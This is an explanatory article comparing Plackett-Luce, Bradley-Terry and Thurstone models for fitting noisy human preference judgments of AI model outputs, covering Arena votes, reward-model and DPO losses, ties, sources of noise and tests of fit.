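# Plackett-Luce, Thurstone and Mallows: which ranking model best fits human judgments of AI outputs

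## Human judgments as ranking data

Developers of AI language models collect human judgments of their models' answers. A person reads two or more answers to the same prompt (the question or instruction a user types) and picks the best or ranks them. Public leaderboards use these judgments to rank AI models. Developers also use them to train reward models, which are programs that predict how much people will like an answer. Those predictions then guide the further training of a chatbot.

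Human judgments of AI outputs are noisy. People disagree about the same pair of answers, and one person asked twice may choose differently. A probabilistic ranking model describes this noise by assigning a probability to every judgment a person might make. Statisticians then use the recorded judgments to estimate a score for each ranked item or a consensus order.

The main candidates fall into three families. The Plackett-Luce model builds a ranking from the top down, with each remaining item's chance of coming next proportional to its strength. Its two-item form, Bradley-Terry, sets the log-odds of a win (the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) equal to the difference between the two items' scores. Thurstone models add bell-shaped random noise to each item's score, and the item with the highest result wins. The Mallows model uses a central ranking instead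 of item scores and makes other rankings less likely the further they are from it.

### Forms of judgment

The simplest judgment is a vote between two answers, and the best-known collection of such votes comes from Arena, a website that opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. *Chatbot Arena*, by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), describes how a visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two AI models side by side, and votes for one before learning the models' names. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users. Every major AI lab now uses the leaderboard, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. Researchers mostly work from Arena's public releases. *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, by Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), uses a log of 1.8 million votes on 129 models up to August 2024. It also uses two smaller releases that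 include the answers, one with 106,134 votes from 2024 and the other with 135,634 from 2025.

Arena also has buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". Analysts must drop these votes, count them as half a win for each side, or give ties their own probability in the model. The choice matters because ties are common, and their frequency depends on the question. In Prolific's *HUMAINE*, more than 20,000 recruited people in the United States and Britain compared AI models on five questions. They called few ties on the overall winner and many on trust, ethics and safety, perhaps because many conversations never touched on those topics.

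MultiPref also consists of two-answer votes, but four people judge each pair. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it holds 10,461 pairs of answers to 5,323 prompts, each judged by two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers. About 26% of the judgments are ties. The annotators also marked whether the better answer was much or only slightly better.

In a best-of-several choice, annotators pick their favourite and do not rank the rest. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces the Community Alignment dataset, in which annotators choose one answer from a set that the researchers sampled to make the candidates differ. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts.

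Full rankings of AI outputs are rarer. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 530 people from 52 countries talked with four AI models at once and then ranked all four. They had also picked the best of the four opening answers, and afterwards they rated each conversation from 0 to 100, so the experiment provides three forms of judgment from the same people about the same models.

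These participants came from an earlier project, PRISM, which collected ratings. In late 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated up to four answers at a time, drawn from 21 AI models, by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each position as a number from 1 to 100, which the rater never saw. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, chose the slider partly because ratings can be converted into an order, but an order can't be converted back into ratings. They concede that a slider is more demanding to use, which adds noise, and that a 70 from one person may not mean the same as a 70 from another. Converting each screen of ratings into an order removes the second problem, because it compares only ratings by the same person, but it discards the size of the gaps between them.

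All these forms can be treated as full or partial rankings. A best-of-four pick is a full order with everything below first place hidden, which *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats as a partial ranking. Four answers have 24 possible orders, six of which start with the chosen answer, so the probability of the pick is the sum of those six orders' probabilities. A vote between two answers is an order of length two. The forms still differ in what they can reveal. Votes on pairs, however many, cannot show whether a third answer on the screen would change the odds between the first two.

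### AI models and single answers as items

On a leaderboard, each item is an AI model, and its score summarizes its performance over many prompts. In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's overall table with 1527 points, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 1520, and places seven to ten were within two points of each other, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest from the Chinese news site IT之家. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) explains the usual scale for such ratings, on which a 400-point lead means 10 to 1 odds of winning. A seven-point lead therefore means odds of 1.04 to 1, or a win in about 51% of votes that are not ties. A noise model that distorts win rates by one percentage point makes an error as large as the lead at the top.

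For a reward model, each item is one answer to a given prompt. Each answer appears in few comparisons, since MultiPref, for example, has only about two pairs per prompt, whereas a chatbot on Arena has a long record of wins. The reward model learns one function that scores any answer to any prompt, including those no person has judged.

Findings about individual answers may not hold for chatbots, and vice versa. Suppose Bradley-Terry holds exactly on every prompt, and half of all prompts are about coding. On coding prompts, chatbot A beats chatbot B 90% of the time, while B and C are evenly matched. On the rest, A and B are evenly matched, and B beats C 90% of the time. A then beats C 90% of the time on both kinds of prompt. Averaged over all prompts, A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry's product rule, A's odds against C equal its odds against B times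 B's odds against C, so those two averages imply that A beats C 84.5% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. Bradley-Terry fails for the chatbots only because the averages mix the two kinds of prompt. Bakshi and colleagues therefore leave open whether the failures they find in Arena's model-level scores carry over to reward models.

### Where the noise comes from

Some of the noise comes from individual people judging inconsistently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same side in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). The rate was 58.6% where they had first called one answer slightly better and 73.9% where they had called it much better. The overall rate is consistent with a judge who follows their usual preference about 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This estimate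 is rough because the sample is tiny and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change. Judgments within one sitting are also inconsistent. When Kirk and colleagues converted the PRISM-X ratings into rankings and compared them with the rankings the same people gave directly, the top choice matched in 68.8% of trials. The Kendall distance, which is the number of pairs ordered differently, was roughly 1.3 out of a possible six.

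People also differ from one another, which is distinct from error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found real disagreement about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs, after setting aside cases where everyone saw a tie or a slight difference. Agreement was 0.268 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They sorted samples of the disputed pairs by hand and traced more than three quarters of the disagreements to factors such as length, technical level or a vague prompt. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases. Asking the same people again would not remove such disagreement, but a model that gives each answer a single score treats it exactly like one person's inconsistency.

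Prompts also differ, as in the coding example above. This source of variation exists only when the items being ranked are chatbots, because each item a reward model scores has a fixed prompt.

Finally, a judge may make the same error on similar answers. A reader who dislikes bullet points will mark down two answers that both use them, and the shared error cancels when that reader compares the two. Bakshi and colleagues found this pattern in PRISM. When one person rated two versions of the same AI model on one screen, the ratings had a correlation of 0.50 after allowing for the models' general level, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. Ranking models that assume an independent error for each item can't represent this correlation.

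How well we can separate these four sources depends on the dataset's design. Several people judged each MultiPref pair, so we can see differences between people in that data. On Arena, one visitor judges each prompt once, so a surprising vote could come from any of the four sources.

AI judges now produce comparisons of the same form cheaply and in bulk, but their noise differs from human noise. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each PRISM-X participant and rank the same four transcripts. The four models' average scores from these simulated rankings had a correlation of 0.99 with the human averages. Yet GPT-4o picked the real person's favourite in only 40.1% of trials, while people matched their own choices in 68.8%. Similar average scores are therefore weak evidence that a noise model fitted to AI judgments describes people.

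### Fitting a model and testing the fit

Maximum likelihood is the standard way to get scores out of judgments. Suppose A beats B in 65 of 100 votes. If A's true chance is p, the probability of that record is proportional to p⁶⁵(1 − p)³⁵, which is highest at p = 0.65, and Bradley-Terry turns this into a score gap of ln(65/35), or about 0.62. With many items each score has to serve in every pair the item appears in, so the fitted probabilities usually miss the observed rates by a little. The method then chooses the scores that make the whole record most probable, or, equivalently, that minimise

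−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ],

where the sum runs over all votes, y is 1 if the first item won and 0 if it lost, and p is the probability the model gave to its winning. Chiang and colleagues fit Arena's scores this way. They give less weight to votes on pairs that the site shows often, since it favours close contests. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so one score can be set to zero, and the comparisons must link all the items, directly or through others, or there is no common scale.

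Accuracy at picking the winner is a weak test of a fitted noise model. If A truly wins 65% of votes against B, models that predict 55%, 65% and 80% all pick A, so all three are right 65% of the time. Bradley-Terry and the simplest Thurstone model differ only in the link function, the curve that turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning. Both curves pass through one half when the scores are equal, so the two models pick the same winner from the same scores.

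Held-out log loss does distinguish the three models above. It is the average of −log p over votes the model has not seen, where p is now the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better. The models would score 0.668, 0.647 and 0.708, against 0.693 for a coin toss. The overconfident one does worse than guessing, even though it picks winners as well as the other two. Differences on real data are much smaller. On Arena votes with ties as a third outcome, Bakshi and colleagues put plain Bradley-Terry at about 1.05, where guessing evenly among the three outcomes would score 1.10, and the improvements they discuss are mostly in the third decimal place. Much of the loss is noise that no model can remove, so it helps to compare the score with a baseline. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026), a study of AI judges, uses a forecast from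 each pair's own past win rate. If Bradley-Terry does worse than this forecast, the paper treats that as a warning of misspecification, meaning that the model's assumptions do not hold for the data.

Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events forecast at 70% happen 70% of the time. The slope of actual log-odds against predicted log-odds is a convenient summary of calibration. The slope should be 1. If it is 1.1, the forecasts are too close to 50%, so pairs forecast at 70% come out near 72%. A model can have a respectable log loss overall and still have a bad slope within one group of pairs.

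A formal goodness-of-fit test checks the hypothesis that some set of scores reproduces the true win rates exactly, and rejects it when the observed rates are too far from the best fit. In *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, Makur and Singh (2025) built such a test for any chosen link function. If every pair of n items is compared k times, the smallest departure from the model that the test can reliably detect shrinks like 1/√(nk), so halving it takes four times as many votes per pair. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) finds that the standard test, from 1940, often misses real violations and does not suit large collections in which most pairs are never compared.

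The related likelihood-ratio test checks whether extra parameters raise the likelihood by more than chance would. It has the opposite problem, because with enough votes almost any improvement is significant. Zilinskas and colleagues added ten terms for combinations of formatting features to a Bradley-Terry model of 137,113 French votes. The test was significant (p < 0.001), but the share of votes the model classified correctly did not improve. Since classification accuracy is such a blunt measure, neither result settles whether the terms matter. The size of any improvement in held-out log loss would be more informative.

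The last check compares direct with indirect win rates. Under the product rule, A's and B's results against shared opponents imply how often A should beat B. This implied rate can be compared with the rate in their direct matchups, which uses separate votes. In the Arena log, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 non-tied votes, while Bakshi and colleagues calculate 60.3% from results against other opponents. Unlike overall log loss, this check can identify a specific assumption that fails, but it works only for pairs with enough opponents in common.

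### Three meanings of "best"

Ranking models for human judgments of AI outputs can be compared on fit, robustness and data efficiency. The model with the best fit gives the highest probability to held-out judgments. Every one of these models is wrong somewhere, and a robust model is one whose estimated order or odds are still useful when its assumptions fail. A data-efficient model needs few judgments before its estimates are reliable.

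There is no reason to expect one model to be best in every case. A model with more parameters can describe more patterns, but those parameters have to be estimated from the votes, and Bakshi and colleagues found that several flexible models predicted unseen Arena pairs worse than plain Bradley-Terry did. A poor fit can also be harmless for some purposes. When the same researchers corrected the odds between related AI models, predictions improved but the leaderboard hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.9999 between the old and new orders. The cruder model is therefore good enough for someone who needs only the order, but not for a lab that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one, because it gets those odds wrong.

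## The Plackett-Luce model

The Plackett-Luce model gives every item a positive weight. When a judge picks the best of several items, each item's chance of being picked is its weight divided by the sum of all their weights. If answers A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1, a judge picks A with probability 4/7, B with 2/7 and C with 1/7. An item's score is the natural logarithm of its weight, so the scores here are 1.39, 0.69 and 0.

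The mathematician Ernst Zermelo used the two-item form to rate chess players in the 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the rule for larger sets in 1959. Robin Plackett published his work on full rankings in 1975.

### Luce's choice axiom

Luce began with an assumption about how choices from a small set relate to choices from a larger one. Let T be the full set of items and S any smaller set taken from it, and let P_T(i) be the chance that a judge picks item i from T. Luce's choice axiom states that

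P_S(i) = P_T(i) / Σ P_T(k), with the sum over the items k in S.

Removing some items therefore leaves the chances of the others in the same proportions. If C is removed, A's chance rises from 4/7 to 2/3 and B's from 2/7 to 1/3, so the odds of A against B stay at 2 to 1. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

The formula with weights takes one more step. Set each weight v_i equal to κP_T(i), where κ is any positive number. The κ cancels from the top and bottom of the axiom, leaving

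P_S(i) = v_i / Σ v_k.

Only the ratios between weights matter, so 40, 20 and 10 describe the same judge as 4, 2 and 1.

According to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Luce justified the axiom by noting that people often choose in stages, first narrowing the options to a shortlist and then picking from it. For a simple decision, the choice of shortlist should not change the chance that a given item on it is finally chosen. Luce accepted that complex choices probably do depend on how people group the options. Choosing among four long chatbot answers is not obviously a simple decision, so the argument is weaker there than for, say, judging which of four tones is loudest.

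### Gumbel noise

The same formula follows from a random utility model, in which noise disturbs each score and the judge picks the highest result. The noise has to follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer right tail, where the probability of a value below x is exp(−e⁻ˣ). Yellott (1977) gives a short proof in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* and credits the result to Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley.

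Gumbel noise is the negative logarithm of an exponential waiting time, the kind that describes how long one waits for a random event with a constant rate. Call item i's waiting time Y_i. Its noisy score is then ln v_i − ln Y_i, or ln(v_i/Y_i), so the item with the highest noisy score is the one with the smallest Y_i/v_i. Dividing a waiting time by v_i multiplies the event's rate by v_i. The judge's choice thus amounts to a race between random alarms, in which A's alarm has four times the rate of C's. The chance that item i's alarm rings first is

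∫₀^∞ v_i e^(−v_i t) · Π e^(−v_j t) dt = v_i / Σ v_k,

where the product runs over i's rivals and the sum over every item on offer. This is Luce's formula again.

Yellott showed that when judges choose from sets of three as well as pairs, Gumbel is the only independent noise of one common shape that satisfies Luce's axiom. With pairs alone, other distributions produce exactly the same win rates, so no number of two-answer votes can show that the noise is Gumbel. Analysts can therefore ignore the Gumbel assumption when working with Arena votes, but they rely on it when working with best-of-four choices.

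Yellott also derives the model from a weaker premise. Someone choosing between coffee, tea and milk should be just as likely to pick coffee when offered k identical cups of each drink as when offered one. Among models with independent noise of one shape, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. The largest of k Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw shifted upwards by a fixed amount, so each drink gains the same amount. However, the argument gives every identical cup its own independent noise, whereas a momentary craving for coffee would presumably raise the appeal of all the cups of coffee at once.

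### Rankings as repeated choice

To get a full ranking, the judge repeats this choice among the remaining items. Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander (2023), in *Learning Rich Rankings*, call this repeated selection. If each choice follows Luce's formula and does not depend on the earlier ones except through what is left, the probability of a ranking is the product

P(1st, 2nd, …, kth) = Π v_j / (v_j + v_(j+1) + … + v_k),

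where v_j is the weight of the item in place j. The three answers have six possible orders:

| Order | First choice × second choice | Probability | As a decimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 4/7 × 2/3 | 8/21 | 0.381 |
| ACB | 4/7 × 1/3 | 4/21 | 0.190 |
| BAC | 2/7 × 4/5 | 8/35 | 0.229 |
| BCA | 2/7 × 1/5 | 2/35 | 0.057 |
| CAB | 1/7 × 4/6 | 2/21 | 0.095 |
| CBA | 1/7 × 2/6 | 1/21 | 0.048 |

Sorting the three noisy scores from highest to lowest produces each of the six possible orders with the same probability as before. In the race between alarms, an alarm that has not yet rung is no closer to ringing than it was at the start, so once A's alarm rings, B and C start a new race for second place.

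The ranking probabilities also agree with the pairwise probabilities. A ranks above B in the orders ABC, ACB and CAB, whose probabilities add up to 14/21, or 2/3. A judge who sees only A and B picks A with probability 4/(4 + 2), which is also 2/3.

### Bradley-Terry in the training of chatbots

With two items, Luce's formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model. Writing u for a score, so that v = eᵘ,

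P(A beats B) = v_A / (v_A + v_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B))) = σ(u_A − u_B),

where σ is the logistic function.

Reward models for chatbots usually rest on this equation. A neural network r takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score r(x, y). For each human vote, in which answer y_w beat answer y_l, the training loss is

−ln σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ).

If the network scores the winner 1.5 and the loser 0.5, it assigns the vote a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31. Minimizing the average loss is the same as maximizing the Bradley-Terry likelihood. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the votes give no basis for comparing scores across prompts.

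Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method from 2023, maximizes the same likelihood without a separate reward model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out the algebra. The usual training goal is a high average reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from a reference version of the chatbot. The chatbot that best meets this goal produces answer y with probability

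π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference version and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x). Both answers in a vote share a prompt, so Z(x) cancels from the difference, and the loss becomes

−ln σ( β ln[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β ln[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the preferred answer's probability and halved the rejected answer's. The implied score gap is 0.1 × ln 4, or 0.14, which gives the preferred answer a 53.5% chance of winning the vote.

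Both methods can also use comparisons of more than two answers. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) put the same implied rewards into Luce's formula to derive DPO losses for choosing the best of several answers and for ranking the top few. Developers have more often split rankings into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

### Ties

Bradley-Terry has no room for a tie. In 1970 Roger Davidson added one by giving the tie a weight of its own, equal to a constant ν times the geometric mean of the two items' weights:

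P(A wins) = v_A / (v_A + v_B + ν√(v_A v_B))

P(tie) = ν√(v_A v_B) / (v_A + v_B + ν√(v_A v_B)).

With ν = 1, A beats B in 45% of votes, loses in 23% and ties in 32%. A ties with the weaker C in only 29% of votes, while two equal answers would tie in a third. When there is a winner, the odds are still v_A to v_B, as in Luce's model. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) extends the idea to comparisons of more than two items.

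Davidson's formula gives two excellent AI answers the same chance of a tie as two terrible ones if the ratio of the weights is the same in both pairs, because scaling both weights equally doesn't change that chance. Arena has separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad", but the formula cannot use this distinction.

### The case for the model

A practical advantage of the Plackett-Luce model is that it is easy to fit. The log-likelihood of a single pick is u_i − ln Σ eᵘ, a linear function of the scores minus a convex one, so each term is concave and so is their sum. The likelihood therefore has no local maxima, other than the global maximum, where an algorithm might stop. *MM algorithms for generalized Bradley-Terry models* (Hunter, 2004) gives simple conditions under which iterative algorithms are certain to reach the one best set of scores. This advantage applies mostly to leaderboards.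 A reward model's likelihood is concave in the scores but not in the neural network's parameters, so training has no such guarantee.

The model can also compare items that nobody has compared directly. If A beats B in two thirds of votes and B beats C in two thirds, their weights are in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, so A should beat C 80% of the time. Any connected set of comparisons determines the true scores this way.

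A finite set of votes has to meet a stricter condition, which Hamilton and colleagues take from a 1957 paper by Lester Ford. For every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. A new chatbot that has won all of its first 20 votes is connected to the rest but fails this condition, so its estimated score is infinite. Analysts can avoid such problems by adding a little artificial data. The software package *Plackett-Luce Models for Rankings*, on R-universe, adds made-up rankings against a hypothetical item when the links between items are weak or missing.

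Another advantage is that a single likelihood can combine votes on pairs, best-of-four picks and full rankings of the same items to estimate one set of weights. If Luce's axiom holds, an answer's weight does not depend on which other answers were shown with it.

Then there is the number of independent arguments that arrive at the two-item form. Hamilton and colleagues collect more than twenty. One of them supposes that each item's total number of wins contains everything the data can tell us about the scores. Imagine that A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, once each. Reversing all three results still leaves every item with one win, so the two records must be equally probable:

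P(A beats B) · P(B beats C) · P(C beats A) = P(B beats A) · P(C beats B) · P(A beats C).

Rearranging this gives the product rule, from which the Bradley-Terry model follows. The model can also be derived by maximizing entropy. Of all the sets of win probabilities that would reproduce each item's observed total of wins, the Bradley-Terry probabilities have the greatest entropy, meaning they add the least further information. Fang and colleagues therefore compare the model's place in paired comparisons to that of the normal distribution elsewhere in statistics. The model also describes a match between two teams that score at random, each at its own steady rate, and stop at the first goal.

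These derivations make Bradley-Terry a natural default, but they are poor evidence about human judges. Each shows that the model follows from some premise, but not whether people judging AI answers satisfy that premise. Hamilton and colleagues also acknowledge that several of the axioms may be one idea in different words. The premise about total wins has a further drawback, because it means the fitted scores cannot reflect a cycle in people's preferences.

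### What would count against it

Plackett-Luce makes definite predictions, but which ones an analyst can check depends on the data. In *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) point out that Luce's axiom defines the model when judges choose from every possible set of items, while the product rule defines it when they see only pairs. They also give a general condition for the mixtures of sets that real datasets usually contain.

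Under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), adding C to the screen leaves the odds of A against B at 2 to 1. Testing this requires judgments of A and B both with and without C. Pairwise votes are enough to test the product rule, by comparing the win rate observed between two answers with the rate implied by their results against a third. Both predictions are most likely to fail when some of the answers resemble each other.

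The model also applies one noise scale to every pair, so a score gap of 0.69 means odds of 2 to 1 whether the two answers are near-copies or have nothing in common, and whether the prompt asks for a poem or a proof. Rescaling the scores can compensate for a change in the overall noise, but not for differences in noise between pairs. An analyst can test whether one scale fits by checking the calibration slope within each group of pairs.

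The model's least familiar prediction is that the probability of a ranking depends on whether judges choose the best answer first or discard the worst first. Suppose they discard the worst first and Luce's formula governs the discarding. To keep the win rates in pairs the same, the weights for discarding A, B and C must be the reciprocals 1/4, 1/2 and 1. The probability of ACB is then the chance of discarding B first, 2/7, times the chance of discarding C next, 4/5. The result is 8/35, compared with 4/21 in the top-down model. ACB and BAC exchange probabilities, as do BCA and CAB, while ABC and CBA keep theirs. Rankings of three can therefore distinguish the two models, although votes on pairs cannot.

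Yellott (1980), in *Generalized thurstone models for ranking*, traces the difference to the asymmetry of the Gumbel distribution. Reversing the ranking also flips the sign of the noise, which is then no longer Gumbel. Models with symmetric noise, such as the normal distribution, give the same probabilities in both directions. Luce's axiom can hold in both directions, with matching probabilities, only if all orders are equally likely. In a computer search over three items, Yellott found that the probability of any order never differed by more than 0.05 between the two directions, and concluded that experiments could hardly detect the gap. That seems too pessimistic. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, using the wrong direction raises the held-out log loss from 1.553 to 1.580 per ranking, and 500 rankings of the same three items would nearly always be enough to identify the right direction. Collecting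 that many is realistic for three chatbots, but not for three answers to a single prompt.

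## The Thurstone models

Thurstone models are random utility models, like the Gumbel version of Plackett-Luce, but their noise is normally distributed. The noise can also be correlated between items, and its variance can differ from item to item. For example, two similar answers can share part of their noise, and a divisive answer can have more noise than a bland one.

### The law of comparative judgment

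The psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced the model in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), which deals with qualities such as the excellence of handwriting or the shade of a grey patch. When a person looks at an item, they form an impression of how much of the quality it has, a reaction Thurstone called the discriminal process. The impression varies from one occasion to the next, and Thurstone assumed that it is normally distributed. An item's score is the average strength of the impression it makes, and the judge prefers whichever item makes the stronger impression at the time.

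The law uses no physical measurements, and in *The Measurement of Value* Thurstone considered this perhaps its main characteristic. A set of scales can show whether someone has judged two weights correctly, but no instrument can do that for handwriting or chatbot answers.

In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, every item has independent noise with the same standard deviation σ. The difference between two impressions is then normal, with mean u_A − u_B. Its variance is 2σ², because the variances of independent quantities add up. A wins when the difference is above zero, so

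P(A beats B) = Φ( (u_A − u_B) / (σ√2) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With σ = 1 and a score gap of 0.5, A wins with probability Φ(0.354), or 63.8%.

Doubling σ and all the scores leaves every win rate the same, so analysts set σ to any convenient value. Case V then has one score per item, like Bradley-Terry, and can predict how often A beats C from the win rates of A over B and B over C. Bradley-Terry adds the two log-odds, while Case V adds the two z-values inside Φ. If both win rates are 63.8%, Case V predicts that A beats C in 76.0% of votes, and Bradley-Terry predicts 75.7%. The two curves are about as close over most of their range. Thurstone valued the law partly because it allows such checks of internal consistency. Makur and Singh name TrueSkill, a rating system for video games, among the later systems built on models of this kind.

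### Unequal and correlated noise

Case V is a special case of the full law, which gives each item its own standard deviation and each pair a correlation ρ:

P(A beats B) = Φ( (u_A − u_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) ).

Thurstone's Case III sets ρ to zero but lets the standard deviations differ. In an example from *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, three handwriting specimens have scores of 0, 1 and 2.5 and standard deviations of 1, 1.5 and 2.25. The second beats the first in 71% of judgments, and the third beats the second in 71% as well, although the second gap is one and a half times the first. Under Case V, the two gaps would be equal and the third specimen would beat the first in 86.6% of judgments, but the true figure is 84.5%. Detecting this difference would take thousands of votes on that pair. Thurstone's *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* compares the two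 cases and describes a criterion for choosing between them.

When a judge's impressions of two outputs are positively correlated, the stronger output wins more often, because shared noise cancels in the comparison. Suppose again that A leads B by 0.5 and both have unit noise, but now the correlation between the impressions is 0.5. The variance of the difference falls from 2 to 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, and A's win rate rises from 63.8% to Φ(0.5), or 69.1%. In the PRISM ratings, the correlation is 0.50 between versions of the same AI model and 0.14 between unrelated models. If the noise in votes had the same correlations, a model with a lead of 0.5 would win 69.1% of votes against another version of the same model and 64.8% against an unrelated one.

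A correlation that is the same for every pair has no visible effect. If it were 0.5 for every pair, each z-value would be √2 times larger than with zero correlation, and Case V would still fit perfectly with its scores multiplied by √2. Case V therefore fails only when the variance of the difference changes from pair to pair.

### The case for normal noise

The usual argument for normal noise is the central limit theorem. A reader's impression of an answer depends on many things, such as mood, attention, the layout and the opening sentence. If these influences are small, roughly independent and additive, their sum is close to normal whatever the distribution of each one. Gumbel noise arises as the largest of many random influences, which is a less natural description of reading. The argument for normal noise is weaker when one influence dominates. For example, if half of all readers notice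 a serious error in an answer, the distribution of impressions has two separate peaks.

Normal noise also makes similarity easy to describe. The difference between two normal variables is normal even when they are correlated, so one table of variances and correlations, called a covariance matrix, covers every pair and every larger set. Plackett-Luce has no parameter for similarity. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, a Thurstone model also doesn't have to assume whether judges pick the best answer first or discard the worst first.

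This flexibility makes the model harder to use. With three or more items, there is generally no simple formula for the chance that one of them comes first, so a computer has to approximate an area under a multidimensional bell curve. The covariance matrix also grows quickly with the number of items, and for 129 chatbots it has 8,385 distinct entries, compared with 129 scores.

### Tie thresholds

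Thurstone's account of impressions suggests a simple explanation of ties: the judge calls a tie when two impressions differ by less than some threshold τ. If A leads by d and the difference has standard deviation s, then

P(A wins) = Φ( (d − τ) / s ) and P(B wins) = Φ( (−d − τ) / s ),

and the remaining probability belongs to the tie. With d = 0.5, τ = 0.5 and independent unit noise, A wins 50% of votes, B wins 24% and 26% are ties. If the correlation is 0.5, A still wins 50%, but B wins only 16% and ties rise to 34%. The model therefore predicts that similar answers tie more often and that their decisive votes are more lopsided, provided the threshold is the same for every pair.

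In 1967, P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper combined the threshold with the logistic curve. In their model, A beats B with probability v_A / (v_A + νv_B), where ν = e^τ.

### A covariance model of Arena votes

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) is the largest application of these ideas to human judgments of AI. It uses 1,374,996 Arena votes on 129 chatbots, covering 3,455 pairs, and 20.4% of the votes were ties. Its model keeps the logistic curve but divides each score gap by the standard deviation of the difference, as Thurstone's law does.

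To avoid estimating 8,385 covariance entries, Ameli and colleagues gave each chatbot i a variance d_i of its own and a position λ_i in a three-dimensional space. The variance of the difference between two chatbots is

d_i + d_j + |λ_i − λ_j|²,

so chatbots that lie close together have less noise between them. With the scores, this makes five parameters per chatbot, or 645 in all. They treated tie thresholds in a similar way. Each pair's threshold is the sum of a contribution from each chatbot, and up to 20 parameters per chatbot determine these contributions.

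They compared 30 versions of the Bradley-Terry, Rao-Kupper and Davidson models, first on the data used for fitting and then on a random tenth held out from fitting. The table shows nine of them. "Error" is the root-mean-square difference between predicted and observed vote counts, with more weight on pairs with many votes. The last column gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between predicted and observed proportions and counts every pair equally. Lower is better for both.

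| Model | Covariance | Parameters | Training error | Held-out error | Held-out divergence (×100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, ties as half-wins | None | 129 | 29.7 | 27.4 | 1.46 |
| Bradley-Terry, ties as half-wins | Variances only | 258 | 26.2 | 27.6 | 1.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, ties as half-wins | Three factors | 645 | 17.4 | 27.1 | 1.55 |
| Rao-Kupper, one threshold | None | 130 | 77.3 | 52.8 | 3.16 |
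| Rao-Kupper, one threshold | Three factors | 646 | 75.6 | 52.6 | 3.31 |
| Rao-Kupper, 10 tie factors | None | 1,419 | 30.9 | 32.7 | 3.17 |
| Rao-Kupper, 10 tie factors | Three factors | 1,935 | 21.1 | 32.0 | 3.25 |
| Rao-Kupper, 20 tie factors | None | 2,709 | 28.8 | 53.0 | 4.14 |
| Rao-Kupper, 20 tie factors | Three factors | 3,225 | 17.9 | 55.8 | 4.71 |

The Bradley-Terry rows are not comparable with the others, because Bradley-Terry predicts two outcomes and Rao-Kupper predicts three. Within Bradley-Terry, adding the covariance cuts the training error by two fifths but barely changes the held-out error. With a single tie threshold, it makes little difference to either error. In both cases, the held-out divergence gets slightly worse. These results come from one random split, so a change from 27.4 to 27.1 is weak evidence of a real difference. Much of what the covariance captured in the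 training data was probably noise.

The flexible tie thresholds did better. With ten factors, the held-out error fell from 52.8 to 32.7, but with 20 it rose back to 53.0, a clear case of overfitting. The tie model's error reduction of two orders of magnitude, reported in the paper's introduction, is for the fit to known data. On held-out ties, the best versions roughly halved the error.

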